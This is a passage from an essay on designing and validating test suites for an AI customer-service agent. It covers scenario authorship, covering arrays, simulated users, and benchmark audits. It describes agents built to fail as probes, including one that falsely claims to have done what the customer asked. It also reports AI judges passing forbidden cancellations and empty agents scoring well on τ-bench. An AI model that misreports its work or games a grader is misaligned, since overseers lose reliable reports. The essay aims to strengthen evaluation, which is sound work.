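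On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote during its investigation that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019).

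According to the agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the software gave most objects it detected a likely goal, which it used to predict their paths. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software gave no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from her movement that she would cross, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and at each switch it discarded the record of where she had been.

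Other people at Uber knew about jaywalkers, but the software's design did not reflect what they knew. The company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their human operators told investigators that they had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also trained its operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, not the missing goal. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk among the contributing factors. The case also concerns a design rather than a test suite. But if the designers had written a suite from the same assumptions about the street, they would have had no reason to include a jaywalker, and the car could have passed the tests.

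After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to pedestrians, and stopped the software from discarding an object's history. When the company simulated the crash with a later version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. That version included several changes, so the simulation does not show how much the new goal contributed.

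### Adding a second author

An obvious remedy is to have more people write the scenarios. Research on usability testing, in which specialists look for problems people have with an interface, shows that one person's list can miss many of the problems others find. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same videotapes of four test sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems in total, of which only 20% were on all four lists and 46% were on just one. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* gives about 17% as the average agreement to expect when evaluators work under few common controls. Across eleven studies of the three most common methods, average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and both experienced and novice evaluators disagreed.

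People can also disagree this much without noticing. Hertzum, Jacobsen and Molich (2002) had 11 usability specialists inspect a website alone and then meet in groups to combine their findings. The findings of any two specialists overlapped by only 9% on average, yet the specialists felt that they largely agreed. They treated their different observations as evidence of the same issues, and the meetings made them more confident in their own inspections. To learn from having several authors, a team should therefore have them write separately and compare their lists before discussing them.

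These lists overlap so little that a second author of almost any kind will add something. But they contain only problems that somebody found. If some needs are hard for everyone to think of, more authors of the same kind will mostly miss them too.

Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a critical program and let the versions vote, in the hope that they will not all fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically that even teams working in isolation should expect their programs to fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. By the same argument, people who write scenarios separately should expect to miss the same users' needs more often than if their omissions were independent, because some needs are harder than others for everybody to think of.

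Suppose that 80% of needs are easy to think of, so that only 10% of authors miss each one, and that 90% of authors miss each of the remaining 20%. (These numbers are invented.) An average author misses

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of needs

which happens to match the 13 out of 50 tests that the Oulu researchers had not thought of. Two authors who work separately both miss an easy need with probability 0.1², and a hard one with probability 0.9². Together they miss

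0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 17%

Someone who knew only the 26%, and assumed that the two authors' misses were independent, would have predicted 0.26², or about 7%. The general formula shows where the difference comes from. If *m* is the share of authors who miss a given need, then

share that two authors both miss = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance measures how much *m* differs from one need to another. Here it is about 10 percentage points, which is the whole gap between 7% and 17%. A variance can't be negative, so two authors of the same kind can match the independent prediction only if every need is equally hard to think of.

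Adding a third author lowers the share of needs that all of them miss only to about 15%. If the needs are weighted by how often they come up in real requests, the covered share is 0.85, the figure assumed earlier for the shop and its three product staff. On these numbers, the shop would need ten such authors to reach the 7% that two would reach if their misses were independent.

### A worse author who helps more

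Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the argument to programs that come out of different methods of development. If *a* is the share of one kind of author who miss a given need, and *b* is the share of another kind, then

share that both miss = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive if the two kinds of author tend to miss the same needs, negative if each tends to catch the needs the other misses, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

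Suppose the shop pairs a member of the product staff with a different kind of author, who has a 30% chance of missing any given need, easy or hard. That is worse than the product staff's average of 26%. But because this author's chance of missing a need is always the same, it has zero covariance with the product staff's. The pair therefore misses 0.26 × 0.30, or about 8% of needs, which is less than half of what two product staff miss.

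An author can be worse still and remain just as useful. Take somebody who misses half of the needs that the product staff find easy but only 20% of the ones they find hard. Alone, this person misses 44% of all needs. The pair misses

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 7.6%

| Authors | Needs that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One product staff | 26% |
| Two product staff | 17% |
| Three product staff | 15% |
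| Ten product staff | 7% |
| One product staff, one who misses 30% of everything | 8% |
| One product staff, one who misses 44% overall but few of the hard needs | 8% |
| One product staff, two who each miss 30% of everything | 2% |

A manager who ranked candidates by the quality of their own suites would always choose the product staff. The table depends on the invented numbers, and the advantage of mixing authors would shrink if the difference between easy and hard needs were smaller. It would also shrink if both kinds of author had much the same blind spots, which is hard to know in advance.

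### Twenty-seven programs

The theory predicts that people who work separately will still fail on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson tested this for programs in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than is plausible if the versions failed independently.

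Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later examined the faults. Some of the programmers had made equivalent mistakes, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. Other versions failed on the same inputs because of mistakes with no obvious connection. Both patterns fit Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which the difficulty lies in the input, so programmers can fail on the same inputs without having copied each other or reasoned alike.

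Supporters of multi-version programming objected that the programmers were students and that the experiment lacked the strict development process they recommended, which might have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had misdescribed their work, and that they had claimed only that nobody should assume independence without evidence. That claim seems right. The experiment covered one small problem, and it does not show that extra versions are useless or how strongly failures will correlate elsewhere. It also studied programs rather than test scenarios. Nobody seems to have asked 27 people to write scenarios for the same agent and then checked what they all missed, which would be inexpensive and useful.

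### Whom to ask

For a shop with time for three authors, the arithmetic favours one member of the product staff and two people from elsewhere.

The product staff know what the agent's tools can do and what the policy allows, so at least one of them has to be involved, if only to help decide the pass criteria. But they are also the people most likely to have the same blind spots as whoever designed the agent, so one is probably enough.

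Support staff are in the same position as Uber's operators. They spend their days reading requests that did not go as planned, and any of them could have told the product staff about gifts. If the shop can ask only one other group, it should probably ask them. But they hear only from people who write in, so they don't learn about customers who gave up after reading the returns page. They may also have applied the current policy for so long that they believe a polite refusal is the correct answer.

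Users can describe needs that no employee has had. But each user knows mainly her own needs, and users are as prone to false consensus as staff are. The shop should therefore pick several users who differ. One might have received a gift, another might share an account with a parent, and a third might have difficulty reading English. The enthusiastic customers who volunteer for a company's feedback panel may be too similar to its staff to add much.

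Outsiders who know neither the shop nor its policy will write some scenarios that could never happen, but this is a smaller problem than it may seem. At Oulu, the researchers had to discard only 14 of the students' 385 test cases as mistaken, contradictory or repeated, and the students wrote 13 that the researchers had missed. Impossible scenarios are also easier to fix than missing ones, because a product manager can delete them in a few seconds. But she may delete scenarios that only seem unlikely to her, so she should have to explain why a situation *cannot* occur before she removes it.

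It would also make sense for one author to write scenarios before reading the refund policy. Given what Leventhal and Teasley found, this author will probably invent a policy and test against it. But the invented policy is roughly what a customer would expect, and any difference from the real one is worth knowing about.

### AI models as authors and judges

An AI model can write 500 scenarios in the time a support worker takes to write one, so many teams will want to use a model to write theirs. They may also use a model to judge the runs, and the agent itself is built on one. Stanford Law School's February 2026 article on StrongDM's software factory objects to this arrangement. It argues that testing is useful because a person who tests somebody else's code brings different assumptions and makes different mistakes. When one model both builds and inspects, those differences shrink, and varying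 the tests can't fully remove the risk that the model misses the same thing in both roles.

The objection is stronger than it first appears, because overlap between the author and the agent causes a problem that overlap between two authors does not. If the author and the agent come from the same model, the author may leave out the requests that the agent gets wrong. If the author's omissions are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, the agent would handle most of the untested requests anyway. In the earlier example, the shop's agent failed 60% of uncovered requests, or 900 conversations a month. If it had failed only 10% of them, it would have failed 150.

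A judge with the same blind spot causes a different problem. The suite might include a gift recipient, perhaps because a support worker wrote the scenario, but the judge might still approve the polite refusal because it seems reasonable to the model in both roles. A person who read that run would probably notice the mistake. A missing scenario leaves no run to read, so a shop with only a few hours of human attention might do better to spend more of them on writing scenarios than on judging runs.

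One reply to the objection is that people still choose the scenarios. The Stanford article describes StrongDM's engineers as curating them, although it also states that no human wrote the test that validated a given output. How well this reply answers the objection depends on what curating involves. If a person only approves or rejects the scenarios a model generates, any scenario the model omits will still be missing.

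Another reply is that human authors share blind spots too, as the three product staff did, so adding a model should be compared with adding a fourth member of the product staff. A model is trained on text about many shops and birthdays, and it might well miss different things than the staff do. By Littlewood and Miller's formula, it could be the better addition even if it is a mediocre author.

Sion and April's experiment with a second agent suggests that some of the shared blind spot may also come from shared context, which is easy to change. A team can at least hide the agent's prompt from its AI author, so that the author doesn't base its scenarios on the prompt's description of the customer.

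A team can go further by using a model from another company, though this may help less than it would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models, which a team would want to use, made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

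Those measurements come from models answering multiple-choice questions and screening job applicants. Writing scenarios is more open-ended, and models' omissions might overlap more or less than their wrong answers do. A shop can get a rough idea of what a model omits by having the model and a support worker each write 50 scenarios independently. If the support worker's list has many gift recipients, shared accounts and lost receipts, and the model's has none, asking the same model for another 500 scenarios is unlikely to help much.

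## Listing what users may want before writing scenarios

A scenario writer will probably start with the first request that comes to mind and then think of similar ones. A team can interrupt this habit by listing the ways requests differ before anyone writes a scenario. Testers call each of these ways a *factor* and the options under it the factor's *values*.

The refund agent needs at least six factors: who is asking, what they want, the state of the order, what information is missing or wrong, what happened in earlier conversations, and whether the agent's tools are working. Suppose one of the product staff, a support worker and a customer each write a list separately, then merge them and keep three values per factor:

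| Factor | Ordinary value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| User | buyer | gift recipient; relative of the buyer |
| Goal | money back | exchange; store credit |
| Order | in time for a return | too late; already partly refunded |
| Information | complete | no order number; wrong order number |
| History | first contact | refused before; promised help before |
| Tools | working | order lookup times out once; order lookup shows old data |

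Crossing the factors gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which is far more than anybody wants to write.

### Twelve scenarios that cover every pair

The usual shortcut is *pairwise coverage*, which requires that for every pair of factors, each combination of their values occurs in at least one scenario. It assumes that most failures depend on only one or two conditions.

There are 15 ways to choose two factors out of six, and each choice has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, which makes 135 pairs. One scenario covers 15 of them. Nine scenarios is the least that could work, because any two factors already have nine combinations, but with six factors nine turn out not to be enough. Mathematicians call a set that works a *covering array*, and their published tables give 12 as the smallest size for six factors with three values each. This is one such set:

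| | User | Goal | Order | Information | History | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyer | exchange | in time | no number | refused | working |
| 2 | buyer | money | late | wrong number | promised help | times out |
| 3 | gift recipient | money | in time | complete | first contact | old data |
| 4 | gift recipient | credit | late | no number | promised help | old data |
| 5 | gift recipient | exchange | part-refunded | wrong number | first contact | working |
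| 6 | relative | exchange | late | complete | refused | times out |
| 7 | relative | money | part-refunded | complete | promised help | working |
| 8 | relative | credit | in time | no number | first contact | times out |
| 9 | buyer | credit | part-refunded | wrong number | refused | old data |
| 10 | buyer | credit | late | complete | first contact | working |
| 11 | gift recipient | money | part-refunded | no number | refused | times out |
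| 12 | relative | exchange | in time | wrong number | promised help | old data |

Gift recipients, for example, appear in scenarios 3, 4, 5 and 11, which together include every goal, every order state and every value of the other three factors.

Nobody has to work out such a table by hand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Covering Array Tables* to help testers design small but effective test sets. NIST points out that the smallest possible size is generally unknown. Software may therefore return a few more rows than necessary, but this hardly matters to a shop.

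An author then turns each row into a story. Scenario 3 might be about a man who got a coat for Christmas and wants the money instead. He has the order number from the gift note and has never contacted the shop before, but the order lookup still lists the coat as undelivered. To write the pass criterion, the author has to decide what he should get. For scenario 7, the author has to decide what the agent may tell a buyer's relative about the order. If the refund policy covers neither case, the staff have found a gap in the requirements before running any tests.

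None of the twelve rows has a gift recipient in otherwise ordinary circumstances, though that was the conversation that originally went wrong. If the agent failed scenario 3, the staff would not know whether the gift or the old data had caused the failure. They should add 13 scenarios, one with a completely ordinary request and one for each of the 12 other values on its own, which brings the total to 25.

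One condition can also hide another. In scenario 2, the customer gives a wrong order number and the lookup times out. The lookup times out only once, because if it never recovered, the agent could not find out that the number was wrong.

The scenarios can still miss failures that need three conditions together. There are 540 combinations of three values, and 12 scenarios can cover at most 240 of them. Covering them all would take at least 27 scenarios, so it is probably better to write scenarios by hand for the few dangerous combinations.

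The method can't supply a factor or value that nobody listed. If the three product staff had filled in the first line of the table by themselves, they might have written "new customer, regular customer, business customer". All 729 combinations would then have involved a paying customer. The table also gives rare and common requests equal weight, so full pairwise coverage doesn't measure what share of users' requests the scenarios cover.

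### Earlier tools for thinking of tests

Some experimental evidence suggests that a list helps testers. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for testing language software that starts from a list of capabilities, such as coping with negation, names or spelling mistakes. In one of their studies, 18 people with experience of such software spent two hours testing a program that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs each. Another six, who received short descriptions of the capabilities, found 5.5. The last six, who had the descriptions and a tool that generates many cases from a template, found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the list.

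Two later tools used language models to help testers think of more tests. With AdaTest (2022), by Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg, a model proposes tests, a person keeps the good ones, and the model proposes more like those. In their experiments, it made users five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as existing methods did. It is very good at finding more problems in areas that someone has already started testing.

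In *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023), Yang and colleagues argued that most research had helped people write test cases but had neglected the choice of what to test. Their tool, Weaver, uses a language model to generate concepts related to a topic and shows the tester a varied selection. It helped both experts and non-experts identify more concepts worth testing, and more diverse ones. A tester who enters "refund" might well see "gift receipt", but would still have to decide whether it was worth pursuing.

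### Splitting what each tool can receive

Another way to get a list is to start from the agent's tools, because every change the agent makes to an order or a payment passes through them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, built a framework that does this, which they later renamed TAI3. For each piece of information a tool needs, an AI model lists the kinds of value a user might give and sorts them into three groups:

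- *Valid*: the agent should carry out the request.
- *Invalid*: the agent should refuse or warn the user.
- *Underspecified*: something essential is missing, and the agent should ask.

If a tool needs a month as a number, 1 to 12 are valid and 13 is invalid, while "last month" depends on the context.

Their smart lock example includes a failure from each group, all by agents built on GPT-4o-mini. When asked to let Tom in for an hour the next morning, the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist. When asked for weekly access, which the lock does not support, it granted permanent access. When asked to let a guest in "tomorrow", it gave the guest access for the whole day instead of asking for a time.

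TAI3 writes one simple request for each kind of value, then rewords it to make a misunderstanding more likely without changing the meaning. A small language model predicts which rewordings are the most confusing, and the framework runs the agent only on those. Across 80 tools in five fields, TAI3 exposed at least one error in 55% to 74% of the kinds of value when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, depending on the field and the group. These percentages are not failure rates for everyday requests, because TAI3 selects requests that are likely to cause errors. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model by the standards of the time.

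Feng and colleagues examined nine existing benchmarks and judged only two, Agent-SafetyBench and ToolEmu, relevant to user intent. They compared TAI3's list with the test cases for six tools from each. Agent-SafetyBench's 60 cases for its email-sending tool cover 4 of the 35 kinds of value on the list, and its 100 cases for a tool that locates a search box cover 1 of 6. ToolEmu has no invalid requests for any of the six tools compared. Across all twelve tools, the test cases cover 35 of 170 kinds, or about a fifth.

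Both benchmarks were built to study safety, and TAI3's own AI model wrote the list they were measured against, so a low score doesn't make them bad benchmarks. But by this measure, most of the 60 test cases for one tool were near-repeats, even though 60 may sound thorough.

Like any tester who starts from a specification, TAI3 misses what the specification leaves out. If the shop's refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a reason, the framework will produce many cases with wrong numbers and missing amounts. The tool's documentation doesn't cover who is asking, so the list would have no entry for a gift recipient. It would also have no entry for a customer who wants something that no tool provides.

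### Needs that users leave out

Some requests give an agent all the valid input its tools need, but the user expects more than she has said. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios, all set on a simulated iPhone, to test whether agents notice these unstated expectations. In each scenario, the request looks simple but the right response is not simple, and the agent can discover the unstated need by looking around the phone.

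In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, one earbud each, and asks the agent to connect the colleague's AirPods. Each earbud normally plays one stereo channel, so the agent should also turn on mono audio to let both people hear everything. It should centre the balance, which is set far to the right, and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it.

Seventy of the scenarios concern unstated goals like this one. In 56, the agent could do something irreversible, such as deleting files that have no backup. Privacy is involved in 46 and accessibility in 33. An AI model simulates the phone using a text file that lists its settings, the available actions and some hidden rules. The agent cannot see the rules or the pass criteria, and it cannot ask the user anything. Another AI model then checks each criterion against the agent's actions and the final settings.

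An AI model drafted each scenario from a made-up person and a library of real iPhone actions. A second model attempted the scenario, and the first made it harder until the second failed. A human author then refined the draft, and two experts checked that the need could be discovered and that other people would share the expectation. Finally, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely.

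GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models tested, satisfied every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%, and the weakest model in 4.9%. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the individual criteria on average, so it often met part of what the user needed. Stronger models have come out since.

The final filter makes these scores hard to interpret. It removed every scenario that all the leading models passed, so the remaining ones are harder than everyday situations, and 48.3% is not an estimate of how often an assistant meets unstated needs. It also removed every scenario that all the leading models failed. This is a sensible protection against unfair puzzles, but it also removes any expectation that all the models miss. The two authors also acknowledge that the scenarios reflect their own perspectives and may not represent other cultures or age groups.

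The shop can still borrow the design by writing a scenario in which the customer asks only to return a jumper, but the order record contains a gift message and somebody else's name. To pass, the agent must check the record and offer whatever the gift policy allows. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter analysed 156 partly successful runs and found that acting without first looking for relevant information was one of three recurring mistakes.

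### Agents that write tests, and categories that need filling

Some newer systems automate the whole process. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) describes an agent that reads the code of the agent under test, interviews that agent's designer one question at a time, and searches the web for ways similar systems have failed. It then lists suspected weaknesses. For each one, it invents a user, converses with the agent under test as that user, and scores the result. The next test is harder after a success and easier after a failure.

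Komoravolu and Mrini compared an automated tester with ten professional annotators on each of two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. Each annotator invented three users per agent, talked to the agent as those users and rated the conversations. The annotators' rounds took days, while the automated tester finished in 20 to 30 minutes. Komoravolu and Mrini report that the tester found more diverse failures than the annotators, but describe the two as complementary. The tester tried many variations on one suspected weakness, while each annotator had their own worries about the agent.

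The interview is the best feature of this design because it can draw out assumptions that the designer never wrote down. It is also a risk because the designer approves or revises the list of weaknesses before testing starts. A designer who has never thought about gifts could strike out "customer did not pay" as irrelevant. Keeping the rejected suggestions and showing them to a support worker would take almost no effort.

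Teams can also look for thin places in a suite they already have. Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026), in *EmailBench*, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that handle email and calendars, built up 206 scenarios in four batches. The first 40 came from failures of a prototype. Another 50 went to neglected areas such as contacts and calendar changes, and 32 introduced different named users. The last 84 filled gaps until each of the 16 categories had at least eight scenarios. (Counts of what people had asked the prototype to do also influenced the topics.)

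This is simple and worth copying, although a count per category is only as useful as the categories. EmailBench also covers less than its number of scenarios suggests. Ten scenarios concern task boards, but the agents in the published experiment had no tools for boards. Thirty specify a user other than the main one, but the software gave every agent the same person's mailbox. Singh and colleagues disclose both problems. A shop that adds a scenario about a gift also needs an order marked as a gift in its test database.

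### How a simulated user works

A written scenario still needs someone to play the user. A fixed script fails when the agent asks a question the script doesn't answer, so many teams use a *simulated user*, an AI model that plays the user in a test conversation.

The best-known example is τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The simulated user receives a private instruction giving its identity and goal, while the agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools. They talk until the simulated user ends the conversation. Code then compares the database with the expected result and, where the task requires it, checks that the agent gave the user the right information. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the simulated user is told to reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and stop only once it has achieved its goal.

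The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), gives the simulated user its own tools, for example to play a customer who has to change a setting on her phone. Two people reviewed each conversation in a set for mistakes by the simulated user, such as ignoring its instructions. The simulated user made far fewer mistakes when the tools and the situation left it little freedom.

Simulated users make it easy to test the same scenario with different kinds of people. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), Chong, Abichandani and colleagues write the persona separately from the task, so that an expert and a novice can bring the same problem to the same agent. Any difference in the results then comes from the user. The effect can be large. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026), agents achieved the goal 72.1% of the time with a tech-savvy simulated user who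 made a simple request, and 36.5% of the time with an error-prone one who made a vague request. With two personas, the shop's 25 scenarios would become 50 conversations without anyone writing more scenarios.

### Comparing simulated users with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far, which replaced τ-bench's simulated user with 451 people. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks with the same agent, and then 31 AI models took the user's role in those tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

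The simulated users were easier to deal with than people. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated users tended to give names and order numbers all at once. People gave less information and were more likely to complain when something went wrong, whereas the simulated users politely tried another approach.

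Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people erred in the opposite direction, producing success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism. A low score with a simulated user therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the test is suitably difficult.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks and a wider range of people, with about 220 participants in the United States and about 40 each in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The 18 shop tasks ranged from ones the agent had always failed with a simulated user to ones it had always passed, so its average success rate with the simulated user was 50%. With the American participants, it was 45.2%.

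The two averages are close because larger differences partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks where it had failed all five runs with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had passed three of the five. The first difference may be partly due to selection, since tasks chosen for five straight failures would probably go a little better on any repeat, and there were only three tasks at each level. Still, a shop that used the simulated user to decide which scenarios needed work could easily have picked the wrong ones.

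The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although there were only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. The standard simulated user produces a single success rate, which doesn't show these differences.

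The choice of AI model to play the user also affects an agent's measured success. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only the simulated user, the agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that upgrades its agent and its simulated user at the same time could mistake the effect of the new simulated user for an improvement in the agent.

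One comparison found only a small gap between real and simulated users. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent that controls a robot and asks its user which object to look for. The agent completed 27 of 50 tasks with a person and 29 with a simulated user, even though the person's replies averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's averaged 30.2. With only 50 tasks, the true difference could be much larger or zero. Short answers may also do little harm when the agent only has to identify an object.

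For coding agents, *SWE-Together* (2026) asked four annotators to read pairs of sessions and pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments, which is close to guessing. But a simulated user can sound human without leading to the same results as a real one. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that different measures of realism ranked the simulation methods differently, and that the method with the most realistic behaviour did not reliably have the most accurate success rate.

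A simulated user is an even less reliable source of satisfaction ratings. In one case from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), the user asked for logo and banner images and the agent produced no image files, but the simulated user called the result "perfect".

Better instructions might help, but the results so far are mixed. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about people, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall match with people and the match in success rates both got worse. Seshadri and colleagues made a narrower change. They told the simulated user to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst.

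### When a simulated user repeats its author's assumptions

The people in the τ-bench studies were also playing roles, with the same instructions and goals as the simulated users, so nobody in either study brought a problem that the benchmark didn't already include. The 14-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found therefore measures how people behave once they have been given a goal. Real customers also choose their own goals, and a comparison based on assigned tasks can't show how much difference that makes.

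Suppose the product staff write this instruction for a simulated user: "You bought a jumper. It doesn't fit, and you want your money back. Your order number is 48213." The shop can run it a thousand times with a thousand personalities, including curt, rambling and furious ones. Every simulated user will still have bought the jumper and know the order number, even if they are supposed to be disorganised.

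The simulated user varies the wording, the order in which facts come out, and the reaction to what the agent does. These variations can make an agent fail, and an author could not script them all. But the instruction sets who the user is, what she wants and what she knows, so any blind spot in the instruction is also in the test. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* makes the same point about willingness, which is a fixed input in τ-bench. A simulated customer who may stop only on success cannot lose patience and shop elsewhere.

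Authors can loosen some of this. They can write the instruction from the customer's point of view and include only what she would know: "Your aunt gave you a jumper for your birthday. It's too small. You have the parcel it came in." They can let the simulated user give up or settle for something other than its original goal, and record which happened. They can also leave the goal open and let the AI model decide what somebody in that position would want, although the model may leave out the same wishes the agent overlooks.

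It is hard to keep knowledge away from a simulated user. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) lists several studies in which AI models playing people knew too much. Some role-played characters revealed facts they should not have known, and simulated pupils showed a curse of knowledge. An AI model playing a confused customer may have the same problem, because it has probably read many returns policies.

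For claims about real users, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full suite with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set that covers easy and hard tasks of each kind. If the agents rank in the same order and the main conclusions hold, the simulated results become more believable. The shop could also give a few of those people no instructions, and instead send each of them a jumper in the wrong size as a present and ask them to sort it out.

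## Checking that the suite rejects bad agents

The shop now has 25 scenarios, but nobody has seen them reject an agent. The easiest way to check whether they can is to run some agents that should fail.

Three bad agents take only a few minutes each to build. One does nothing and answers every message with a blank. Another politely refuses every request. The third says it has done whatever the customer asked but does none of it. No shop would release any of them, so someone should review every scenario that any of them passes.

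### The agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues tried the first of these on τ-bench in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 out of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. Its airline score was higher than that of an agent built on GPT-4o, which had passed 35%.

In the tasks that the silent agent passed, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes without reading the policy or looking up the ticket.

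Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in a few tasks that require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact. The check for these tasks searches the agent's reply for the exact text of the fact, so an agent that recited the entire database would pass.

People have since corrected much of τ-bench, though apparently not this weakness. *SABER* (2025), an audit by Amazon researchers, found contradictory booking policies and vague instructions, such as "pay with the credit card" for a customer who had several. The researchers released a cleaned version. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench and *τ²-Bench*, included fixes from Amazon and others in its next version, τ³-Bench. The fixes corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks, and tightened some criteria.

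But *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March release still scores airline tasks by the final database and any information the agent had to give. *Concordat* (2026) describes the same rule in the next release. The shop tasks changed more. Most now also allow an AI judge to check statements about the conversation, although only 40 of the 114 tasks contain such statements.

A completely silent agent might do worse today because its conversations might never end. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reports that τ²-bench scores only conversations that the agent or the user ends. Transferring the customer to a human counts as an ending, though, and *SENTINEL* (2026) notes that the transfer does not affect the grade. An agent that immediately transferred every customer should therefore still pass any airline task that requires no change and no information. None of these papers reports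 testing such an agent on the corrected tasks, so the share it would pass is unknown.

*Agents' Last Doubt* reports an accidental example of such an agent. A program trained to choose an agent's next move chose to hand the customer over at all 6,771 decisions. This happened because the training set-up cut the practice conversations short, which left every other choice with a score of zero.

A shop can avoid most of this by pairing its scenarios. For each customer who returns a jumper too late, it adds one who returns a jumper in time, and it counts a pass only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that refuses everybody then scores zero on the pairs, and so does one that refunds everybody. Anthropic gives similar advice from its work on web search in Claude. Its team tested questions that need a search, such as the weather, alongside questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.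 Testing only the first kind could have produced an agent that searches for almost everything.

### Judges that believe the agent

The agent that falsely claims success mainly tests the AI judge. A judge that reads only the conversation sees a satisfied customer and a confident agent. In a case from *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), two leading AI models each gave an answer at least 0.85 out of 1, even though the agent had never opened the document its answer depended on.

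In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured the opposite fault, an agent that acts when it should have refused. He ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it, the conversation ends pleasantly, and the judge gives a pass.

Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes like this one. The AI judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document. A stronger model passed six. A simple rule that used no AI caught all 11 by checking whether the database had changed and whether it should have.

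Applying that rule requires knowing in advance whether a change is due. A company handling live requests usually doesn't know this, but a scenario's author does, and can record it as a yes or a no. The rule is crude, since a refund of the wrong amount to the wrong person would pass, but it is a sensible minimum for every scenario in which an agent can move money.

Im also found that the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. A team that reruns its judge and gets the same verdicts therefore has very little evidence that the judge is right.

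### Twenty damaged refund agents

Agents that do nothing or refuse everything are easy to catch, but real faults are usually smaller. Programmers check whether their tests catch small faults by using *mutation testing*, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978. A tester makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests. If every test still passes, the changed copy has *survived*. The share of copies that the tests reject is the *mutation score*.

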